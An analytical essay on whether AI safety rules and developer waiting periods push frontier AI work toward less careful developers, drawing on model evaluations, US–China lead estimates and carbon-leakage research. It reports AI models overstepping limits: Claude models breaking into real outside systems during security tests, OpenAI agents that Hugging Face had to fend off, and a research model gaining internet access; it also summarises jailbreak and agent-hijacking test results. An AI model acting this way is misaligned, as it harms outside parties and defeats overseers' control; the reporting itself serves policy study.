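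The warnings may have been sincere despite these outcomes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under it. The AI Act also changed after Altman's remark. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the draft, and that some of the changes it wanted had appeared in a later version. A company that obtains a milder rule no longer has that reason to leave, so counting only departures would understate the threat's influence.

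Companies change where they are incorporated much more readily than where they work. In 2022 Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, stopped requiring unanimous shareholder approval for such a move. Since then Tesla and SpaceX have reincorporated in Texas, and Dropbox has chosen Nevada, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*. Tesla moved after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package. Reincorporation changes which state's law governs disputes between shareholders and directors. It wouldn't free a developer from SB 53 or the AI Act, so these moves would be poor evidence that AI rules push development elsewhere.

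Inference Magazine expects companies to become more mobile as AI does more of their work. Unlike employees, who have homes and families, an AI agent can run in whichever data centre is cheapest or least regulated. If AI comes to do most AI research, a developer could move much of its research by renting different computers. That would weaken one of the main reasons companies have stayed in California, though they would still need chips, electricity and customers.

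The large American developers have so far stayed in California under SB 53. But the leading ones had already promised to do much of what the law requires, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that delayed a new model by several months.

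## Whether less careful developers gain when careful ones slow down

If American developers can't easily move abroad, the case against strict rules rests mostly on the claim that Chinese rivals would take their place. That is a safety argument only if those rivals are less careful.

### Duties in China, the EU and the United States

China has had binding rules for AI developers longer than the EU has. The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China's extensive framework challenges the idea that global rules must start with America and its allies.

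| | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding national or EU-wide rules | Since 2023 | Since 2025 | None specific to frontier AI, though California and some other states have laws |
| Official check before a public launch | A security assessment | Not routinely, but the Commission can demand an evaluation | None required |
| Dangers the rules mainly address | What a chatbot tells the public | Biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control | Catastrophic risks, under California's law |

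The law is a poor guide to whether Chinese or American developers take more care. China's 2023 rules apply only when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, and they exempt research it keeps to itself. A Chinese developer could obey them and still release an open-weight model that helped a criminal abroad break into computers. American developers have fewer legal duties, but the largest have made safety commitments of their own.

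### Safeguards, disclosure and accidents

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, published results for three models from DeepSeek and four from American companies. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. The US government wants American AI to win, and its commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The choice of jailbreak may have exaggerated the gap, but it's unlikely to account for one that large.

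Newer Chinese models have done better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. None of the published attacks for hijacking agents worked on it. But it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks with no stated malicious purpose that involved building exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

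The comparison with American models isn't quite even, because CAISI tested those models with the extra filters that their developers add to the public versions, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests. But anyone who downloads the model gets it without those filters and can also remove its built-in safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. How often an open-weight model refuses therefore matters less than what it can do and whether its developer should have published it.

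The committees give a recent example of the danger. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports, they used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Chinese developers also publish little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found that only 31 had a published safety result and only nine had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies could have run tests privately, and a count of American releases by the same method would make the figure easier to judge. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that only three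 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results by 2025, and that none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter chip controls on them, but its figure agrees with the SemiAnalysis count.

American developers look worse when judged by their accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were given a simulated task, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests. Hugging Face had to work hard to fend off OpenAI's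 agents in the incident that alarmed Amodei, and used open-weight models to do it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These incidents don't show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones. Chinese developers disclose so little that outsiders might never hear of a similar accident in China. Their models may also be less able to cause one. In September 2026 Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers couldn't yet perceive the risks that American ones described and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). If Xu is right, Chinese developers will run into the same dangers as they catch up.

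In the break-even formula, x is the harm per unit of work at the developers who gain. The evidence suggests that x is higher in China for misuse, because Chinese developers release capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Nobody has comparable figures on loss of control for the two countries.

### What Chinese advisers and officials say about slowing down

When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

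On 2 December, two senior advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who directs a national AI strategy institute, objected to letting a few company chiefs set the pace of development and preferred to leave it to evidence and market forces. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where companies face strict safety rules but can still innovate. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, was more cautious, warning that leading developers might not know beforehand when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

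A month earlier, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had taken the danger more seriously. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

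The advisers' position may be closer to the essay's than it seems. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which resemble the systems Amodei fears most. A narrow agreement on self-improving AI therefore looks more achievable than a general slowdown. But neither a panel discussion nor an essay binds developers, and for now American legislators would be unwise to assume that China will slow down too.

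### How far ahead American developers are

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, American companies have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese one matching it. For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5. But the likely ranges overlap, at about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, so a single comparison could easily be wrong by months. The average over several years is more reliable.

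A separate Epoch AI analysis found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China may have been catching up, or it may just have had a few good months.

Other estimates from autumn 2026 are closer to the long-run average. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentioned a gap of up to nine months and linked it to chip controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

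Developers' own benchmark scores usually suggest a much smaller lead. DeepSeek's results for its V4 Pro model put it about two months behind the leading American models when it came out in April 2026. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing any results, included some that weren't public, and found a gap of about eight months. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
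|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing known software bugs | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles, not fully public | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The gaps are smallest on the best-known tests, probably for two reasons. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions sometimes end up in the training data. Many of these tests have also become too easy to tell strong models apart.

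CAISI's method makes the problem with easy tests clear. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high on any task. The same difference in ability makes little difference to success rates on tasks that DeepSeek already solves almost every time. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, but if DeepSeek solves an easier task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time.

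Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, compared better with American models at coding than at hacking. In July 2026 it took first place from Anthropic's best public model on a popular coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A week after its release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

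Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts. A rival's model can therefore be dangerous well before the rival catches up. The gap may also be smaller in hacking than in overall capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, but about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier.

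All these estimates are based on models that companies have released or let outsiders test, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best model to itself.

### How much a waiting period would slow the leaders

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much Amodei's proposed waiting period and Anthropic's shorter one would delay two milestones. Lifland gives these median results:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
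|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In this model, AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. During a waiting period, developers keep working with the older AI and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. That is presumably why the first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of one wait, even though a developer would have to wait many times. The lost progress builds up from one AI to the next, so the second milestone is delayed further.

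The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models that are significantly more capable, so it would probably cause less delay. The 14-day figures assume that the developer keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. The medians also come from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and nobody can yet check the forecasting model against what happens when AI automates AI research.

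In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next main training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. But even if it were several times larger, it would be tiny compared with the American lead, so claims that the pause gave China a big opportunity would need some other basis, such as lost customers.

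### Why the lead shrinks by less than the delay

When American developers delay, their lead over Chinese developers shrinks by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese developers learn from American models and papers and so are also held back to some extent. A four-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to three months only if Chinese developers made all their progress independently.

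Suppose the leader would have reached some capability in January and its rival in August, seven months later. A rule delays the leader by four months, to May. If half of that delay passes on to the rival, the rival arrives two months late, in October, and five months of the lead remain. In general:

**Remaining lead = lead − delay × (1 − share passed on)**

A seven-month lead would change as follows:

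| Leader's delay | Nothing passed on | Half passed on | 80% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 6.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 5 months | 6.2 months |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | 1 month | 4.6 months |
| 24 months | 17 months behind | 5 months behind | 2.2 months |

Lifland estimates delays of at most five months, which would leave some of a seven-month lead even if none of the delay passed on to the developers behind. A five-month delay could eliminate a four-month lead, the smallest that Epoch has measured. A two-year slowdown, which Amodei has suggested could greatly reduce the risk, would leave some of a seven-month lead only if more than about 70% of the delay passed on.

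The formula overstates how much a long slowdown by the leader would delay its rivals. A rival learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, and it has nothing left to copy once it catches up. The share of the leader's delay that passes to rivals would therefore fall during a long slowdown.

Nobody has measured that share, but there is good evidence that some Chinese developers depend on American models. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing federal investigations, reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this copying. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese developers from building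 their own data pipelines. Both the committee and Anthropic want tougher action against China, so they have reason to emphasise copying over Chinese skill.

The test results for Kimi K3 are also consistent with copying. The model did much worse at hacking than its other scores implied, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may learn to produce similar answers without learning to carry out a long attack. But Moonshot could also have concentrated on coding, or lacked the computing power for more training. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of American ones, which suggests either a lot of copying or very efficient research.

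How much a delay slows other developers also depends on the rule. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could still sell its new model immediately. A Chinese developer could then start copying the model on the first day, or use it to speed up its own research, which Anthropic says Chinese developers already do with American models. The Chinese developer would benefit from the new model while the company that made it had to wait. Delaying the release as well would prevent this, but the company would lose sales.

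Anthropic argues that stopping illegal copying and closing gaps in the chip controls could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that worked, an American delay would slow China less, but the larger lead would more than make up for it. A five-month delay would leave 13 months of an 18-month lead if China didn't slow at all, compared with 4.5 months of today's seven-month lead if China slowed by half as much as America. This depends on whether the controls can do what Anthropic expects, which Abiri doubts.

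### Customers who switch

A less careful developer can also gain customers without taking the lead. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It also uses one to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told US House committees that replacing one could take six months. The committees also investigated the company behind the coding tool Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

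These companies weren't trying to escape safety rules. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a letter to DoorDash in which the committees' chairmen acknowledged that companies might choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise. The final report adds that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance that customers want. Huxiu reports that Chinese models can cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American models. The usual saving may be much smaller. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similarly capable OpenAI model, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

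Caution may still have contributed to the shortage of American open-weight models. A developer that worries about misuse has a reason not to publish its model's weights, and without them customers can't download and adapt the model. But companies also keep weights private to protect their profits, so caution doesn't explain the whole shortage.

Chinese developers also gain less from these customers than one might expect from the numbers. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models on American servers or other computers they choose, and both said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Their use therefore doesn't directly finance the next Chinese model. That could change, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Chinese government has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, in which case American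 customers would need a replacement.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is a better test of whether caution drives customers to rivals, because Anthropic turned customers away for safety reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month, April 2026. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 66% for the preview version of Mythos, but scored 41% to Mythos's 57% at building exploits. Some customers Anthropic turned away could therefore get a partial substitute within weeks. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, which CAISI turned off to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI must also have been developing GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement.

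The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer, which it doesn't name, found the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai about as good as the Mythos preview at building complete exploits. Z.ai would presumably have released this model whatever Anthropic did, so the release isn't evidence of leakage. But holding a model back may protect the public for only a few months. Those months can still be useful. Anthropic says that Firefox, one of the projects with early access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025.

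The Pentagon is the clearest example of a customer that changed suppliers because a developer set limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

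OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks in late February, soon after talks with Anthropic broke down. This was substitution, but the work stayed in the United States, with a developer subject to the same laws. Whether it was also leakage depends on how much less careful OpenAI's terms were. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it also let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon could switch quickly because the limits were Anthropic's own. If a law had imposed the same limits on every American developer, switching to OpenAI wouldn't have removed them.

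## Evidence that would tell real leakage from apparent leakage

The Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI was easy to trace because the customer and its reason for leaving were public. Most claims of leakage start from vaguer evidence, such as a late release or a country's falling share of new models. A researcher then has to show that a rule caused the change and that less careful developers took up the work.

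### Lags that a rule didn't cause

A late or missing product can look like the effect of a rule for at least six other reasons:

| Other explanation | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|
| A trend that began before the rule | A similar decline in earlier years, with no sharp change when the rule began |
| A worldwide slowdown | A similar fall in countries that lack the rule and don't depend on the country that has it |
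| Low-value products dropping out | A much smaller fall once researchers weight each product by how much people use it |
| Commercial launch order | Equally late launches in similar countries without the rule |
| Strategic delay | Internal records showing that the product was ready and the company's lawyers had cleared it |
| Selective counting | A gap that shrinks or reverses once the count includes every product, whichever country got it first |

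The American drug figures show why the trend before a rule matters. In Grabowski and colleagues' main equation, research productivity was already falling by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960. Anyone who compared only the averages before and after the 1962 amendments would have blamed the law for a decline that began before it.

New drugs' share of sales fell, which was evidence that companies hadn't dropped only minor products. GovAI's main count of late AI releases gives minor and leading models the same weight, so weighting each model by its number of users would be a useful check.

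Mistral's releases could help test whether developers simply launch at home first. If they do, Americans should get the French company's products late, just as Europeans get some American ones late. GovAI's count can't show such delays, because it covers four American companies and measures each release against its American date.

Strategic delay is the hardest of the six to detect from outside, but timing can help. If a company releases a product soon after a political dispute ends, and neither the product nor the law has changed, the law probably wasn't the obstacle.

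### How movement distorts a comparison

A study can compare changes, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did with Italy and its neighbours, by subtracting the control country's change from the regulated country's. This works only if the rule doesn't affect the control country, so it doesn't work if the rule pushes activity there.

Suppose that only two countries do AI work, a regulated country and a control. Each does 100 units, and both would have stayed at 100 without the rule. The rule reduces the regulated country's output to 80.

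| What happens to the control | Regulated country | Control | Result of the comparison | True change in the regulated country | True change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Work moves there | 80 | 110 | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| An echo reduces its output | 80 | 95 | −15 | −20 | −25 |

Suppose work moves, so that the regulated country loses 20 and the control country gains 10. The comparison gives −30, which overstates the regulated country's loss by half, while the world has lost only 10. If the control country is also less careful, the leakage rate is 50%, but nobody could tell that from the −30 alone. In an echo, the control country loses work too, so the comparison makes the rule look milder than it was, even though the world has lost more than the regulated country.

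Movement and an echo can also cancel out. If ten units move to the control while an echo removes ten of the control's own, the control stays at 100. The comparison then correctly gives −20 for the regulated country but shows none of the movement.

A second control country would help if it neither gained nor lost work because of the regulation. If it stayed at 100, comparing the regulated country with it would show the true loss of 20, and comparing the first control with it would show the gain of 10 or the loss of 5. Such a country is hard to find in AI because so many countries depend on American models.

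*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) separates two errors that arise when a policy's effects cross borders. The unregulated places used for comparison no longer show what would have happened without the policy, and regulated places affect one another. If California and New York both regulate AI developers, for example, California's results will include some effects of New York's law. Butts proposes ways to remove both errors and to estimate the effects on neighbours separately. In AI, the closest "neighbours" may be places where the same company already rents computers, even if they are far away.

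A popular alternative is the synthetic control, a weighted average of several countries that matches the regulated country's past. It can make the problem worse. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) explains that the method may give the most weight to the countries that the policy affects most. A country that closely resembles the regulated one may be both the best match and the easiest place to move to. Leaving out every affected country doesn't fully solve this, since few may remain and a mistake about which ones are affected can cause a large error. The paper's method estimates the effects on the controls along with the main effect, but it needs many observations from before the policy, and frontier AI has a short history.

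### How climate economists looked for carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem, called carbon leakage, for years. Under an emissions trading system, companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. This raises their costs and may push production toward places without such a system.

Some researchers study carbon leakage by modeling the economy to predict what a permit system will do, while others measure what happened after one began. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of both kinds. The predicted leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell elsewhere, for example because cleaner technology spread.

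The studies of actual results found much less leakage in some places than in others:

| What researchers measured | Combined result |
|---|---|
| International trade | No statistically significant effect |
| Emissions within the same company | No statistically significant effect, though some Chinese companies moved emissions to sister companies |
| Electricity trade between American states | A small rise in coal power outside the regulated states, and a larger but very uncertain rise in other power, mostly gas |
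| Investment | A clear shift toward places outside the system |

The models and the measurements differed partly because a model can estimate leakage across the whole economy, including the effect of cheaper fuel on countries without permits, while measurements usually cover one channel at a time. Recessions and electricity prices can also hide the effect of permits in real data, whereas a model can hold everything else constant. The policy researchers measured was also milder than a full carbon price, because the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits in the early years.

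The models' predictions depended heavily on their assumptions. Studies that modelled the whole economy predicted leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower studies. The predicted rate also fell by almost five points for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that a system covered. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. But many models assumed that capital couldn't move between countries, which ruled out the investment shift that the measurements later found.

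Evidence from China's pilot carbon markets suggests that even light rules can cause leakage. The carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne, yet researchers found that companies had moved investment within about three years. Investment may respond before output does, so a study of AI should look at plans for new data centres and offices as well as finished models.

The best template for testing leakage in AI is a study of relocation within companies. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked the emissions of 1,122 companies by region between 2007 and 2014. The EU's permit system covered 261 of them. If these companies had moved emissions abroad, Europe's share of their total should have fallen relative to its share at the other companies. It didn't, and the results ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. The covered companies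 also reduced their emissions outside Europe.

Companies that already operate in several countries can move work more easily than others, so this result is strong evidence against relocation under a modest carbon price. It doesn't show whether substitution occurred, because the calculation would not include a foreign rival that took a European company's customers. Similarly, American AI developers' training records could reveal relocation, but not what Chinese developers gained.

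Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite a survey of about 800 European manufacturers. Those in the permit system were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices might make them shrink their European operations by up to 10%. A study of French manufacturers found that companies in the system cut emissions by 8–12% without cutting jobs. These findings don't contradict each other, because the survey was about future prices and the French study measured responses to past ones. But stated plans were weaker evidence than records of what companies did.

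The size of carbon leakage is still uncertain. *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022) describes it in its subtitle as "some, but not too much, probably".

### The data that would show leakage in AI

Climate researchers have one great advantage, which is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it. The danger of an AI training run depends on who carries it out and how, so a study of AI leakage also has to measure care. It would need five kinds of data:

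| Data | Who holds them | What developers must already disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation by place and owner | Developers and data-centre companies, with public estimates from Epoch AI | In the EU, the amount of computation behind a model, to regulators who ask for it |
| Staff moves | Employers, with partial information in public career profiles | Nothing specific to AI |
| Internal release decisions | Developers | Nothing routinely, though regulators can demand some documents |
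| Release dates and features of matched models | Anyone who collects public announcements, as GovAI did | In California, a new frontier model's release date and the kinds of output it produces |
| Safety practice at the destination | Developers and government testing centres | In California, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; in the EU, more detail for regulators |

Data on computation must include both place and owner to show whether companies have moved their training. When Chinese companies moved training to rented servers in Malaysia, figures by place alone would have shown only growth in Malaysia, and figures by owner alone would have shown no change. Epoch AI estimates the size and ownership of large data centres from sources such as satellite images and building permits, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre is being used to train a new model or to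 answer customers' questions.

The share of a developer's computation done at home can fall even if the developer has moved nothing abroad. Suppose a developer does 60 of its 100 units of training at home, and a year later does 90 units at home and 110 abroad. The home share has fallen from 60% to 45%, although training at home has grown by half. This matters more in AI than in heavy industry because computation has grown so quickly. Researchers would have to look at amounts as well as shares, and compare the developer with similar ones not subject to the rule.

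Career profiles can show when a researcher leaves one developer for another, though some people update them late or leave out their location. The US Department of Labor also publishes employers' applications for skilled-worker visas, including the place of work, but these cover only foreign staff. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will provide a little more information, because listed American companies must report how many people they employ and describe their main properties.

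Records of internal decisions would settle many arguments about motive. If a company decided to delay a product before anyone proposed the rule it later blamed, the rule wasn't the original reason. Embedded evaluators might be able to record such decisions as companies make them. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Evaluators studying leakage would still need permission to publish the dates and reasons.

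Researchers matching models across countries should compare the same features, because a European version may arrive on the same day as the American one but lack voice or image features. Comparing release dates alone would miss this difference.

Evidence is most lacking on safety practices in the destination jurisdiction. Outside tests such as CAISI's provide some for models that anyone can download, but they can't show how carefully a developer supervises a model internally.

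### Tests on changes already under way

Researchers can use several recent changes to look for leakage. They should state their predictions before seeing the results, because a determined reader can make almost any pattern fit either view.

| Change | Prediction if there is leakage | Prediction if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act enforcement since August 2026 | European customers turn to less careful developers faster than customers in control countries do | Some models may arrive late, but customers wait or choose equally careful developers |
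| Different laws in American states | Frontier developers move work out of California faster than other technology companies do, to places where they take less care | Both groups follow similar trends |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Less careful rivals gain customers, staff or capability faster than before | Rivals keep to their earlier trends or slow down too |
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | Less careful rivals gain researchers or close the gap in the following months | OpenAI catches up, and rivals' progress doesn't change |

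The AI Act's training threshold could help researchers separate the Act's effect on launch delays from the effects of privacy law and launch habits. The Act presumes that its strictest safety duties apply to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose that models above this threshold reach the EU 40 days later than Canada, and models below it 30 days later. Only about ten days of the delay could then be due to the stricter duties, and most of it would have some other cause. Larger models may differ in other ways, so researchers should check whether the ten-day difference existed before the Act.

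A lag of that kind would not be enough to show leakage. Researchers would also need to know which models Europeans used while they waited, and cloud companies hold much of that information. Britain would be a risky control, since an EU rule may delay British launches too.

Enforcement may also be too mild in its first months to show much. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers began. Its first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), but answering questions is much less of a burden than delaying a model. Stronger action is possible. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU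 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Dechezleprêtre and colleagues faced a similar problem when studying the EU's permit system, which gave companies little reason to cut emissions or move them before 2008. They argued that any leakage should appear after the rules tightened.

American states are a good place to look for relocation because moving between them is easy. Chen and colleagues suggest that regional systems may leak more than national ones for this reason, though the evidence they reviewed was mixed. A developer could move researchers from San Francisco to Austin without leaving the country, and Texas has no law for frontier models comparable to California's. If developers stayed in California even under a demanding state law, a similar national law would be unlikely to drive them abroad.

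SB 53 isn't demanding enough for that test, and a company that moved to Texas would probably still have to comply if it offered its models in California. A better test might use the law's revenue and computing thresholds. Its fullest duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. If leakage is real, less careful developers just below those thresholds should gain ground on the ones just above, or companies should keep their models barely under the computing threshold. Some economic models of carbon permits predict a similar shift toward smaller, dirtier companies that the system exempts. But there are so few frontier developers that one successful product could decide the result.

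Congress could end this experiment by overriding the state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Such a law would preserve the differences between state laws that researchers need.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short to detect in estimates of the American lead over China, which have ranged from four to 14 months in Epoch AI's work. If each measurement of the lead were typically wrong by two months, researchers would need about 128 independent measurements before the wait began and another 128 afterwards for a half-month change to be twice as large as the typical error in the comparison. No developer releases nearly that many frontier models.

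The training delay lasts longer, at least six weeks, but it is a flawed test for other reasons. Anthropic chose when to delay, and companies are more likely to delay when they have little to lose. It also made other changes at the same time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work, and The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If a rival catches up in 2027, the cause could be the delay, the loss of those employees from other projects, or the rival's own good work.

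Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the wait and the delay. If investors had expected rivals to take much of its business, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, because the shares had dropped below their original price the week before and could have risen for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Customers could keep using existing products, so they had little reason to switch, and a study of customers would probably find nothing whether or not research had shifted to rivals. Comparing the planned and actual dates of training runs in OpenAI's own records would show the effect on research more clearly. If the company made up the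 lost days within a few months, little work was left for a rival to take.

Rival developers are also poor controls for that September. Amodei had called for a slowdown a week before OpenAI's pause, and six companies signed the White House Accord during it. A rival that grew more cautious in response would have slowed down too, so a comparison with it would understate how much the pause set OpenAI back.

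Anthropic plans to wait after every model that advances the frontier, so researchers could make these tests more useful by combining results from several waits. Amodei has also said that the company may lengthen the wait. If leakage is real, rivals should gain more during longer waits, and an unrelated event is unlikely to produce that pattern repeatedly.
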